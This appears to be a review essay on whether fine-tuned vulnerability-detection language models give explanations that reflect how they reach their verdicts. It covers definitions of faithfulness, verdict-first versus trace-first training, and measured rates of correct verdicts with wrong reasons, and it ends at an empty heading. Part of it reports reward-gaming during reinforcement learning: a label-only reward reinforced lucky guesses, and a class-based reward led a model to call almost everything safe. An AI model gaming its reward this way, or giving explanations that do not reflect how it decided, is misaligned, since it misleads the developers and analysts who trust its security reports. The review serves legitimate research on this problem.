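# Do fine-tuned models' vulnerability explanations reflect how they reach their verdicts?

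## What does it mean for a vulnerability explanation to be faithful to its verdict?

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker can exploit, for example to crash a program, read private data or run their own code. Language models can look for vulnerabilities by reading source code, and researchers often fine-tune them for this, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. These detectors usually return a verdict, which is the final decision that the code is vulnerable or safe, and an explanation, which is any text that gives reasons for the verdict. A reasoning trace, or trace, is a step-by-step explanation that comes before the verdict.

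The explanation may describe how the model reached its verdict, as people tend to assume, or it may be plausible text that the model has learned to put next to verdicts. In the second case, the verdict depends on something else in the code, such as variable names or the general look of a block.

### The task and the training

Most research on these detectors works at function level, where the model receives one function, sometimes with a little surrounding code, and decides whether it is vulnerable. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe the usual task as a mapping $f: C \to \{0,1\}$ from a code snippet to a label. They argue for a harder version in which the model must return both a verdict and its reasoning, and succeeds only if both are right. A known problem with working on single functions is that the check that makes a function safe may be in its caller.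 *From SFT to RL* (Li, Yu and Wang, 2026) cites several studies in which models that saw only an isolated function made up assumptions about the rest of the code.

Researchers sort flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of weakness types. CWE-787 is the out-of-bounds write, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. CWE-416 is use after free, where a program keeps using memory it has already released.

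Many test sets consist of patched pairs, the same function before and after its security fix. The two versions share almost everything except the flaw, so a model that only recognises the kind of function that tends to be vulnerable will give both the same verdict. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, fine-tuned five models and observed this. Models trained only on labels scored well when the safe examples were unrelated functions but raised many false alarms on patched code. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) identifies two problems with patched pairs. The patch is often a single added line, so models trained on the pairs can learn shortcuts, and some patches do not work, which leaves the "safe" version insecure.

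Fine-tuning takes three usual forms. In supervised fine-tuning the model sees a question $q$ with a target answer $o$, and training raises the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer given the tokens before it:

$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o|} \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

The training target may be a label alone or a reasoning trace followed by a label. A stronger teacher model usually writes the traces, and a smaller student model learns to reproduce them. When the target includes a trace, the verdict is a token or two among perhaps hundreds, and the training loss falls when the student predicts the verdict better, whether or not it uses the trace to do so.

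Preference training gives the model a better and a worse answer to the same question and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) are the common methods. According to *VULPO* (2025), the teacher model for the detector R2Vul wrote the better reasoning trace from the true label and the worse one from the flipped label. The worse trace therefore has both the wrong verdict and wrong reasons, so the student model cannot learn from the comparison which of the two mattered.

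In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers itself and a reward function scores them. The popular variant, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), gives answer $i$ the advantage $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{std}$, where $r_i$ is the answer's reward and the mean and standard deviation are computed over the group. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If the reward checks only the verdict, and three of four answers get it right, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The wrong answer receives an advantage of about −1.73, and each right answer receives about +0.58, whether its explanation describes the real flaw or an invented one.

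### One function, one wrong reason

Here is a short C function with a real flaw in it.

```c
int store(const char *src, size_t len)
{
    char buf[64];

    if (len > 64)
        return -1;

    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    buf[len] = 0;
    return process(buf);
}
```

The buffer has 64 bytes, numbered 0 to 63. The function rejects lengths above 64, so the `memcpy` always fits. But a length of exactly 64 passes the check, and the next line then writes a zero to `buf[64]`, one byte past the end.

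Suppose a model returns the verdict "vulnerable" and explains that `memcpy` copies `len` bytes into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length. The verdict is right, but the explanation is wrong because the code checks the length two statements earlier. The weakness class does not reveal the mistake, because the overflow the model described and the actual one are both out-of-bounds writes.

Real models also give correct verdicts with wrong explanations. Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, the paper behind the SecLLMHolmes benchmark, print an example from a general Google model with no security fine-tuning. The function it was given allots four bytes of output per input character, but an ampersand expands to five. The model answered "vulnerable" because of a missing check on the input length, but the code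 contains that check. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, give a use-after-free example, also from a prompted model. A stale comment suggested that a helper function releases a cache entry. The model relied on the comment and placed the flaw at the next access to the entry, but the function being checked releases the entry further down and then reads the entry's name.

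### Correct, consistent, faithful

An explanation is *correct* if it names the code's actual flaw, as established by the security fix or an expert. Lu and colleagues test this by comparing the root cause in a model's answer with a reference diagnosis, and they fail answers that point to the wrong variable, function, path or check. They do not grade every step leading to the root cause, and they do not grade the reasoning at all when a model calls patched code safe. Correctness in this sense therefore applies mostly to explanations for vulnerable code.

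An explanation is *consistent* if its text supports the verdict it comes with. Hu and colleagues use an automatic auditor to check two things: consistency and what they call code adherence, which is whether the source code supports each claim in the trace. The `memcpy` explanation is consistent, since an unchecked copy would be a vulnerability, but it fails the code adherence check.

An explanation is *faithful* if the verdict depends on the stated reasons, so that changing them changes the verdict. Readers can check the other two properties from the code and the answer alone, but to check faithfulness they have to change something and run the model again.

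The three properties are independent. The table lists the four combinations of correct and consistent for the function above. In each row, the explanation is faithful if the edit in the last column changes the verdict and unfaithful if it doesn't, which makes eight cases.

| Model's answer | Correct | Consistent | Edit that tests faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "`buf[len]` overflows when `len` is 64": vulnerable | yes | yes | correct the length check |
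| "`memcpy` has no length check": vulnerable | no | yes | bound the `memcpy` |
| "`buf[len]` overflows when `len` is 64": safe | yes | no | correct the length check |
| "`memcpy` has no length check": safe | no | no | bound the `memcpy` |

In the two inconsistent rows, an explanation could be faithful only if the model went from "this line overflows" to "safe" and would change its verdict if the line did not overflow. This is logically possible, but in practice a contradiction is at least a hint that something other than the text of the explanation determined the verdict.

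### What faithfulness predicts

The second row has the right verdict and a plausible but wrong reason. Two edits distinguish the possibilities. The first bounds only the copy, by replacing `len` in the `memcpy` call with the smaller of `len` and 64. Since the function has already rejected anything larger, the program behaves as before and the one-byte overflow remains. The second edit makes the code safe by correcting the check to `len >= 64`, and leaves the `memcpy` line alone.

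Imagine three models that all give the `memcpy` answer on the original function but decide in different ways.

| Version of the function | Truth | Verdict rests on the stated `memcpy` claim | Verdict rests on the real overflow | Verdict rests on the mere presence of `memcpy` and a fixed buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable | vulnerable |
| `memcpy` bounded | vulnerable | safe | vulnerable | vulnerable |
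| Length check corrected | safe | vulnerable | safe | vulnerable |

Only the model whose verdict rests on its stated claim has a faithful explanation, and its verdict is right in one case out of three. The model that reacts to the real overflow is right in all three, though its explanation is both incorrect and unfaithful. The crude pattern-matcher is right in two. Faithfulness is therefore distinct from accuracy, not a weaker form of it. It depends on whether the verdict rests on what the explanation states, so a model can give a faithful explanation of a wrong verdict by stating the false belief that led to it.

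A single changed verdict proves little, because the bounded `memcpy` also looks more careful than the old one, and a model may have learned that careful-looking code is usually safe. Researchers therefore test many functions, measure how often the verdict changes (the flip rate), and compare different edits.

### Where the definition comes from

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. From this distinction they derive two rules for testing faithfulness. Tests should not rely on human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could see whether it matched the model's reasoning would not need the explanation. Tests should not rely on human-written reference answers either, because a wrong prediction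 needs explaining as much as a right one. By these rules, an expert who marks the `memcpy` explanation as wrong has not measured its faithfulness, though the assessment is still useful.

One family of tests they review, erasure, deletes the parts of the input that the explanation treats as decisive and checks whether the decision changes. They note that this assumes each part contributes on its own, an assumption they decline to endorse. The assumption is plainly shaky for code. The overflow in the example comes from the buffer size, the check and the index together, so enlarging the buffer to 65 bytes would remove it just as correcting the check would. A good test has to change the condition that the explanation states, which deleting a line may not do.

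In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues apply the causal requirement to each stated reason. If an assertion in the trace can be negated without changing the answer, it was irrelevant to the answer. They also require the trace to disclose all the causes that mattered. A trace could pass the negation test on every sentence and still leave out a suggestive function name that strongly influenced the verdict.

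Explanations probably can't be strictly faithful in every case. Jacovi and Goldberg think so because any explanation simplifies the process it describes, and someone will always find an input where the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. A fine-tuned detector could then get a mixed result. For example, its explanations might determine the verdict on missing null checks but have no effect on it for integer overflows.

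Evidence from other tasks suggests that faithfulness and correctness differ in practice, not just by definition. For *FAITHCOT-BENCH*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label traces from four general models on logic, factual, mathematical and biological questions. The experts labelled the trace unfaithful for 185 of the 790 right answers (23%) and faithful for 189 of the 393 wrong ones (48%). But they judged faithfulness by reading the traces, a method that Jacovi and Goldberg rule out. Some of the signs the experts looked for, such as skipped steps and contradictions, are also closer to inconsistency than to a missing causal link.

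Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, include fine-tuned models in their study, though for classifying ordinary text. They asked models to list the input words behind an answer and compared the lists with words that human annotators had picked. To test faithfulness separately, they masked the listed words and checked whether the prediction changed. When they fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, its accuracy rose but its agreement with the annotators fell from 43.1 to 30.0 on a scale of 100. On a fact-checking task, agreement rose slightly. Fine-tuning a model to answer more accurately therefore does not reliably make the words it lists match those that people choose.

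### Why it matters to the person reading

Hu and colleagues identify sorting reported bugs and writing patches as two uses for explanations in security work. Faithfulness matters for both, but in different ways.

A developer who follows the explanation will bound the `memcpy`, leave the overflow in place and run the detector again. If the explanation was faithful, the detector will now return "safe", which seems to confirm a patch that didn't fix the overflow. If it was unfaithful, the detector may well return "vulnerable" again. That verdict is correct, but the developer has already made the suggested change and may take it for a false alarm. In both cases, the wrong explanation first misleads the developer into patching the wrong code. Lu and colleagues report a real example from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose model. It correctly flagged a function as vulnerable but attributed the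 flaw to a harmless `sprintf` call, and it described the `strncpy` call that contained the bug as good practice.

An analyst who filters alarms reads the same explanation for a different purpose. They look for the length check reported as missing, find it in place, and close the alarm. If the explanation is faithful, this is sound reasoning about the tool, because the verdict rested only on a misreading, even though the code happens to be vulnerable. If the explanation is unfaithful, refuting it does not refute the verdict, which may have been a response to the real overflow. An explanation that checks out supports the flaw it names, but it shows how the model decides only if the verdict depended on that flaw. Barez and colleagues warn about this kind of misplaced trust among professionals who use explanations to validate a model's recommendations.

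An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose explanations are random content words when it is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the explanations made of words and would make better decisions, without learning anything about how the system works.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

Some security papers use "faithful" differently. Ullah and colleagues define faithful reasoning as giving "the right reasoning for the right answer or vice versa", and measure it by comparing both the reasoning and the answer with a reference. By that definition the `memcpy` explanation is unfaithful however the model reached its verdict, but in the causal sense it is faithful if the verdict depends on the `memcpy` claim. Conversely, a model that names the right flaw but reaches the right verdict on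 other grounds is faithful by their definition and unfaithful in the causal sense.

Barez and colleagues take a middle position, calling an explanation faithful only if it is sound reasoning and also reflects how the model decided. But Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, warns against confusing faithfulness with giving the true argument for the answer. Shen and colleagues likewise hold that a trace with mistaken steps can be faithful if the model made those mistakes in reaching its answer.

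Only the causal sense of faithfulness addresses whether an explanation drives a verdict. A low "faithfulness" score, as Ullah and colleagues use the term, means that right answers and right reasons often don't occur together. That is a finding about correctness and doesn't show what the verdicts depended on.

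## Does it matter whether the model writes the explanation before or after the verdict?

A fine-tuned detector can write its explanation before or after its verdict. The order matters because most language models write from left to right, and each token can depend only on the text before it. In these models, the written explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

### Two ways to factor an answer

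Let $x$ be the code, $r$ the explanation and $y$ the verdict. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021), in *Are Training Resources Insufficient?*, wrote out both orders for text classification. A trace-first model has the form

$$p(r, y \mid x) = p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

and a verdict-first model has the form

$$p(y, r \mid x) = p(y \mid x)\; p(r \mid x, y)$$

The joint distribution of verdicts and explanations can be factored in either order, so a model that fitted it perfectly would give the same verdicts whichever it wrote first. Real models only approximate this distribution, and the order changes what they have to learn to predict at each step.

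In the verdict-first form, the factor for the verdict $y$ does not include the explanation $r$. The explanation therefore can't have caused the verdict within that output, and rewriting it afterwards doesn't change the verdict. *Neuro-Symbolic Financial Reasoning via Deterministic Fact Ledgers and Adversarial Low-Latency Hallucination Detector* (Agand, 2026) uses this ordering to save time. Its checker for financial claims stops after the label and writes its analysis only if someone wants it.

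An explanation written after the verdict can still be faithful if the model detected a flaw while reading the code, answered "vulnerable" because of it, and then described that flaw. Training on explanations can also affect a model's verdicts, because the same weights produce both. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) found that student models learned better when the explanation came after the label in training examples than when it came before, and that the students did not have to write any explanation at test time.

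In the trace-first form the explanation can influence the verdict, but nothing forces it to, because the code $x$ is still in view when the model writes $y$. The overall chance of a verdict is

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, r)$$

If $p(y \mid x, r)$ is the same for every trace the model might write, the trace is decorative.

One way to test whether a model has chosen its answer before it writes a trace is to measure that answer's probability before the trace begins. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) did this with models answering four-option medical exam questions. Before training on a teacher's traces, the model gave its eventual answer an average probability of 0.75 with no trace written. After training, that probability was 0.64, and the lowest point along the trace fell from 0.69 to 0.49. The paper concludes that the trained model does not simply pick an answer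 and then write reasoning to fit it. That seems right, but the leading option still stopped changing early, after 1.69 steps on average. A change in probability during the trace also doesn't show that the content of the steps caused it. Tests that alter the trace address that question more directly.

### How much of the training loss the verdict gets

The usual training loss averages over all tokens in the target. With a 400-token trace and a one-token verdict, the verdict makes up about 0.25% of those tokens, whether it comes before or after the trace.

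Token share is only a rough guide to what the model learns, since easy tokens contribute little loss. Suppose the trace tokens have an average loss of 0.2 each and the model is undecided about the verdict, which gives the verdict a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The verdict then still accounts for only about 0.9% of the total loss.

The order affects how hard the verdict is to predict, because a good explanation usually gives the answer away. Jang and Lukasiewicz trained a classifier that saw only human-written explanations, without the sentences they explained, and it recovered the right label 97.9% of the time on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. In training, a student model that writes the explanation first therefore predicts the verdict right after text that nearly contains it, especially if the teacher already knew the label when writing the explanation. That student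 can get the verdict right without learning much about how the verdict relates to the code, whereas one that writes the verdict first has to predict it from the code alone.

Even so, Agand had trouble with the verdict-first order. His targets had one label token and about 150 tokens of analysis, so the label made up less than 0.7% of the loss. The model reached a low validation loss by writing fluent, generic analyses and defaulting to the majority label. On pairs of records that differed by one planted error, it changed its answer almost at random. To fix this, he multiplied the loss on the two main labels by 50, which works out to a label share of about 25%. With a 400-token trace, the same weight would give about 11%.

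Other researchers have changed the loss in different ways:

- For a toxicity classifier, *ToxiFrench* (2025) raises the weight on the final conclusion as training goes on.
- *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) has the model produce labels and explanations as separate outputs, with an adjustable weight between their losses.
- *Finetuning Large Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2024) computes the loss on the verdict alone, for a detector that gives no explanation.

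These methods all give the verdict more weight, but none makes it depend on the explanation. A model trained with *ToxiFrench*'s weighting can still get the label right without using its reasoning trace, although the paper presents the weighting as a way to align the conclusion with the reasoning.

### iAudit, where separate models decide and explain

*Combining Fine-tuning and LLM-based Agents for Intuitive Smart Contract Auditing with Justifications* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes iAudit, a system that checks smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. iAudit also produces the verdict first, but it uses different models for the verdict and the explanation.

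They collected 1,734 vulnerable functions, along with the cause of each vulnerability, from 263 professional audit reports. For safe examples, they used 1,810 functions that a GPT-4-based procedure could not match to any known vulnerability. They had GPT-3.5 expand the auditors' explanations, which were often terse.

The Detector is a 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model, fine-tuned to output only "safe" or "vulnerable". It answers five differently worded prompts about the same function, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. The Reasoner, which Ma and colleagues fine-tuned separately, then receives the code, the Detector's verdict and a request for the reason. It writes ten candidate explanations, one for each of ten prompts, half of which include the functions that call the code or that the code calls.

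Two agents choose among the candidate explanations. Both run on Mixtral, a general model without security fine-tuning. The Ranker picks the best candidate or merges several, following ten rules, one of which is to reject any explanation that describes code not in the input. The Critic reviews the choice and can accept it or ask for a new ranking or a merge. The loop runs for at most five rounds.

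On 709 test functions, the Detector had an accuracy of 91.1% and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.912. But GPT-4, used as the judge, rated only 37.99% of the explanations as matching the real cause. GPT-4's own explanations scored 24.13% on the same test.

The design makes it likely that explanation and verdict agree, because the Reasoner starts from the verdict and the Ranker rejects reasons unrelated to it. But it cannot ensure that the explanation describes how the Detector decided, because the Reasoner is given the Detector's answer but not what produced it. The later stages also cannot correct the verdict. If the Ranker finds a possible vulnerability in code judged safe, it must reject the explanation, but the "safe" verdict remains unchanged.

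The two models read the same code, so they may well respond to the same flaw. Ma and colleagues also describe cases where the models probably did not. The vulnerable functions in their data were longer than the safe ones (a median of 49.5 lines against 35.5) and more complex. Ma and colleagues blame this difference for ten false alarms on complex code that only iAudit raised. If they are right, an accurate explanation of those verdicts would have been that the function looked complicated. But the Reasoner had learned from audit findings, so it presumably described a security flaw instead.

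### Comparisons of the two orders outside code

The cleanest comparison comes from medicine. In *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction*, Su, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two general models to predict from health records whether a person would develop dementia within five years. They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that a random person who later develops dementia gets a higher risk score than a random control, so 0.5 is guessing. Over 504 combinations of training and decoding settings, models trained on labels alone averaged 0.734, while models that wrote a free-form explanation first averaged 0.604.

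Su and colleagues then moved the same explanations after the label. Performance recovered to 0.814 for one model and 0.788 for the other, slightly above their label-only counterparts at 0.782 and 0.771. Because the two orders contain the same tokens, the verdict's small share of the loss can't explain the gap. Poor explanations are also an unlikely cause, since a clinical expert rated a sample of them highly, and explanations of the same kind improved predictions when the researchers put them in the prompt as worked examples.

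In Su and colleagues' account, the model learned to predict from explanations written with knowledge of the correct label, then had to rely on its own, less reliable explanations at test time. If so, the explanation-first predictions did depend on the explanations and were worse because of them. The best explanation-first model's errors fit this account. It flagged healthy controls on weak evidence such as smoking or high body weight, and missed some future patients because their records had no explicit dementia code. But Su and colleagues did not edit the explanations to see whether the predictions changed with them, and they compared the two orders for only one disease.

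Jang and Lukasiewicz had seen a similar pattern in 2021 with T5, a much smaller language model. They trained one copy to explain and another to predict from the input and the explanation, then compared this pair with a model that predicted first. Predicting first was more accurate, by a wide margin on commonsense questions. Most of the gap closed when they trained the predictor on machine-written explanations instead of human ones, which supports the idea of a mismatch between training and use. On the commonsense questions, this change raised accuracy from 55.96% to 65.13%. The predictor may have learned to cope with flawed explanations. But the model that predicted first reached 65.05% with no explanation to read, so the predictor may instead have learned to ignore them.

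In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. They trained each model to write the same explanations both before and after the answer, then asked for one order or the other at test time. The table shows the models' scores on images that contradict a sentence, beside the results from the other two studies.

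| Study and task | Model after fine-tuning | Measure | Explanation first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, dementia | Qwen2.5-7B | ROC-AUC | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Su and colleagues, dementia | Qwen3-8B | ROC-AUC | 0.676 | 0.788 |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz, sentence pairs | T5-base | accuracy | 89.22% | 90.81% |
| Jang and Lukasiewicz, commonsense questions | T5-base | accuracy | 55.96% | 65.05% |
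| Liang and colleagues, image contradicts sentence | Qwen-VL | F1 | 87.4% | 88.4% |
| Liang and colleagues, image contradicts sentence | LLaVA | F1 | 83.5% | 86.4% |

Liang and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the same answer in both orders, and treated high agreement as a sign of faithfulness. This is hard to accept, because the answer may stay the same simply because the explanation has no effect on it. In an extreme case from their data, LLaVA before fine-tuning nearly always chose the first of two images, which gave it 98.7% agreement between orders but 0.8% accuracy on a task where the second image was always right. The disagreements are more informative. Without fine-tuning, Qwen-VL scored 79.2% on contradictions when it explained first and 52.1% when it answered first, so writing the explanation first probably affected the answer.

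Explaining first also helps when a problem needs intermediate steps. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) reports that ordinary left-to-right models are much less accurate on reasoning problems when a prompt makes them answer first. Dementia risk, by contrast, depends on many weak signals, which a model may be able to weigh without writing anything down. The better order for vulnerabilities may well depend on the flaw, because some are obvious from one line and others require following a value through several branches.

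### Comparisons on vulnerability data

Ma and colleagues trained two models on their smart contracts, each of which outputs both a verdict and an explanation, one with the verdict first and the other with the explanation first. They compared these models with iAudit's separate Detector. Both had similar precision to the Detector but missed more vulnerable functions. Ma and colleagues discuss the two models together and don't say which order is better.

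They suspected that the long explanations outweighed the verdict in the loss, so they added training examples with labels only. Detection improved significantly, to an F1 score of 0.843, still below the Detector's 0.912. This supports their suspicion but doesn't prove it, because the extra examples also trained the model more on the task. Prompt wording mattered about as much. When they trained the Detector on one prompt instead of five, its F1 score fell to 0.828.

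Other vulnerability studies compare training with and without explanations, and their results conflict. *Towards Explainable Vulnerability Detection with Large Language Models* (2024) found that adding explanations did not significantly reduce detection performance. *VulnLLM-R* reports better detection with a trace than without one, most clearly on weakness types missing from the training data.

Huang and colleagues found a less favourable trade-off. Adding a trace before the verdict cut Qwen3-8B's false-alarm rate on patched code from 62.5% to 43.0%, but it also cut the share of real vulnerabilities the model caught from 72.4% to 49.3%. The difference between those two rates, a rough measure of how well the model distinguishes vulnerable code from patched code, shrank from 9.9 points to 6.4, and it shrank for four of their five models. The traces seem mainly to have made the models less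 likely to answer "vulnerable".

The teacher that wrote those traces knew the correct labels, as in the dementia study, so the same mismatch could be a factor here. Huang and colleagues did not train a verdict-first model on the same traces, so their results can't distinguish between the effect of learning from explanations and the effect of having to write one before deciding.

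## How often is a correct verdict backed by the wrong reason?

Estimates of how often a correct verdict comes with a wrong reason range from about 6% to about 89%, largely because researchers count different verdicts and grade explanations by different rules. Most of the models tested were not fine-tuned for security.

### Where the 30.3% figure comes from

Lu and colleagues provide the most direct estimate, finding a wrong reason behind 30.3% of correct verdicts. They started from the CVE list, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. For each vulnerability, GPT-5 read the fix, the official description and the developers' discussion, then wrote a short diagnosis of the root cause. Two of the researchers worked out the causes of 100 vulnerabilities without seeing GPT-5's diagnoses, and their conclusions matched GPT-5's every time. The team added 14 more vulnerabilities after resolving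 conflicting evidence by hand. Each of the 114 vulnerabilities had a vulnerable and a patched version, giving 228 samples.

Ten general-purpose models, ranging from Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-3.5 to Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, examined every sample along with related code, such as the functions that call it or that it calls. None was fine-tuned for this task. With a basic prompt, the models judged whether the code was vulnerable, and with a guided prompt, they judged whether it had a flaw from a given weakness class. Each model returned a verdict and a root cause, and GPT-5 labelled the cause as a match or mismatch with the reference diagnosis.

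Across both prompts, 725 of 2,394 correct verdicts (30.3%) had a mismatched cause. The rate was 34.6% with the basic prompt (406 of 1,172) and 26.1% with the guided prompt (319 of 1,222). The basic prompt is closer to ordinary use, since a developer checking new code does not know which class of flaw to ask about.

The researchers also read 400 of the outputs and sorted the wrong reasons into twelve types. One of the most frequent was ignoring evidence against the claim, such as a check that the code already contains. The earlier `memcpy` answer makes this mistake. Inventing variables or function calls was less common, so the models mostly misread real code. The earlier `strncpy` example also comes from this paper, though Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced it, was not one of the ten models.

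### Which verdicts the figure counts

Each prompt produced 2,280 verdicts, half of them on vulnerable code, so at most 1,140 could have correctly flagged a vulnerability. Both totals of correct verdicts, 1,172 and 1,222, are higher than that, so they must include functions that a model correctly called safe.

The same totals give accuracies of 51.4% and 53.6%, where guessing would score 50%. Many of the correct verdicts were probably lucky, and lucky verdicts can be expected to come with wrong reasons.

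GPT-5 probably graded the reasons for "safe" verdicts too, although the paper's scoring scheme leaves that entry blank. It processed all 4,560 outputs and labelled 2,846 as mismatches. Subtracting the 725 with correct verdicts leaves 2,121 mismatches among 2,166 wrong verdicts, so only 45 wrong verdicts were not labelled as mismatches. If GPT-5 had left missed flaws unlabelled, the ten models could have missed at most 45 flaws in 2,280 chances. That is hard to believe, because Lu and colleagues single out a model that caught just over 80% of the flaws as having artificially high recall. Some of the 725 may therefore be patched functions that a model called safe for a poor reason.

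This makes it impossible to calculate the exact rate for correct alarms, which are the verdicts a developer would act on. The rate for individual models can be much higher than 30.3%. With the basic prompt, Llama-3.1-8B flagged over 80% of the vulnerable functions but gave the right cause for fewer than 10%, so at least seven in eight of its correct alarms had the wrong reason.

A rough calculation is possible for Grok-4. It had 128 correct verdicts and 100 wrong ones with the basic prompt, and 39 of the correct ones had a wrong reason. If $TP$ is the number of vulnerable functions it flagged, its F1 score is

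$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + 100}$$

The paper reports this score as around 60% to 65%, which implies 75 to 93 correct alarms. If all 39 wrong reasons belonged to those alarms, between 42% and 52% of the correct alarms were backed by a wrong reason. The share was lower if some of the wrong reasons belonged to "safe" verdicts.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The expert readings of the 400 outputs also provide a check on GPT-5. The experts disagreed with 9% of its mismatch labels and 1.5% of its match labels. Applying those rates to the 725 mismatches and 1,669 matches among correct verdicts gives

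$$\frac{0.91 \times 725 + 0.015 \times 1669}{2394} \approx 28.6\%$$

This correction assumes that the judge made errors at the same rates on correct verdicts as on all outputs, which may not hold. About three-quarters of its mismatch labels went to wrong verdicts, where the label is often easy to assign because a model that called a vulnerable function safe can hardly have named the flaw. The judge's errors may therefore have been concentrated among the correct verdicts. If every false mismatch label was on a correct verdict, about 256 of the 725 mismatch labels on correct verdicts would be errors, and the corrected rate would drop to roughly 20%. If none were, the rate would be about 31%.

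The correction also assumes that the reference diagnoses are complete. Each one describes only the flaw that the developers fixed, so if a model found a second, real flaw in the same function, its explanation would still count as a mismatch.

### Patched pairs and cosmetic edits

Models do worse when they have to be right about both the vulnerable and the fixed version of a function. Lu and colleagues report that even Grok-4 and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned correctly about both versions in fewer than 30% of pairs. The remaining pairs include those where the model never found the flaw, so this result doesn't support their conclusion that a model that identifies a flaw fails to understand its fix more than 70% of the time.

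The researchers also tested whether models still give the right reasons after edits that don't change a program's behaviour. They took 100 small synthetic programs from the Juliet test suite, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, then applied edits such as renaming variables and inserting code that never runs. The lines containing the root cause stayed the same. They measured a version of the F1 score that counts an alarm as correct only if its stated cause is right.

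With the basic prompt, the average score fell by 26.7 points, from about 53 to 27. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 69 to 23, and QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, fell from 89 to 72. With the guided prompt, the average fell by 14.5 points, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved slightly. The paper does not make clear whether the original programs in this comparison kept their revealing comments and names. If they did, part of the loss came from removing those hints. Either way, a model's ability to name the right cause in a simple program often depended on details unrelated to the flaw.

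### What is known about fine-tuned detectors

In *From SFT to RL*, Li and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, in several ways. They also examined 400 outputs, apparently from the untuned model, to see how far a correct label can be trusted. The model correctly labelled 138 functions vulnerable. Only 16 of those answers also named an acceptable weakness class, and nine of the 16 gave an unrelated cause. About eight of the other answers gave the right cause despite naming the wrong class. In total, about 15 of the 138 correct verdicts had a correct explanation, so roughly 89% were backed by the wrong reason.

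For the fine-tuned versions, the researchers report only scores based on the root cause, which count an alarm with the wrong reason as a missed flaw, so there is no label-only score for comparison. The table shows how often each version was right about both the vulnerable and the patched code in a pair, and how often it named the right cause in the vulnerable code. The last column adds the pairs in which the model reported the original flaw in both the vulnerable and the patched code.

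| Version of Qwen3-4B | Right on both versions | Right cause in the vulnerable version |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 7.5% | 8.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on filtered traces | 15.0% | 17.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, label-based reward | 11.5% | 12.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, checklist-based reward | 21.1% | 26.0% |

Fine-tuning at most tripled the share of correct diagnoses, and the best fine-tuned version still failed to name the real flaw in about three-quarters of the vulnerable functions. Those failures include both functions it called safe and functions it flagged as vulnerable but explained incorrectly. The scores don't separate the two, so they don't show how often the fine-tuned models gave a wrong reason for a correct verdict.

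The last two rows do show that rewarding labels and rewarding explanations produce different models. The checklist is a list of points that another model writes for each training sample from the known flaw. It covers the type of vulnerability ($r_1$), its location ($r_2$) and its cause and consequence ($r_3$):

$$R = 0.4\,r_1 + 0.2\,r_2 + 0.4\,r_3$$

The `memcpy` answer has the right verdict and the right type of flaw but the wrong line and the wrong cause. It scores +1 if the reward is based on the label or the weakness class, and −1 if it is based on the root cause. The checklist gives it 0.4 out of 1, so training still favours it over an answer that gets the type wrong.

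Li and colleagues found that the model performed worse after reinforcement learning with the label reward than after supervised fine-tuning alone. They think the reward reinforced lucky guesses. With the weakness-class reward, the model learned to call almost everything safe, because that is easier than naming the right class. The root-cause and checklist rewards both improved the model.

One student was trained on traces that its teacher wrote after seeing the vulnerability description and the patch. It did about a third as well on pairs as a student trained on traces written without that information and then filtered for correctness. It also cited CVE numbers and types of flaw that had no basis in the code it was given.

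A fine-tuned model in Lu and colleagues' paper did much better at naming causes. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on traces from DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline for their own training method, DAGVUL, and tested it on 114 samples from SVEN, an older collection of real vulnerabilities. Its reported scores imply that it named the right cause in 49 of 57 vulnerable functions, so at most eight of its correct alarms, or 14%, had a wrong reason. But the same scores imply that it also raised false alarms on 46 of the 57 patched functions, so it rarely recognised that the flaw had been fixed.

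There is too little evidence, and it varies too much, to give one typical rate for fine-tuned detectors. The closest figure to a direct rate for a fine-tuned system comes from iAudit, described earlier, where a separate model wrote the explanations and only 38% matched the real cause.

### Wrong reasons that come from missing context

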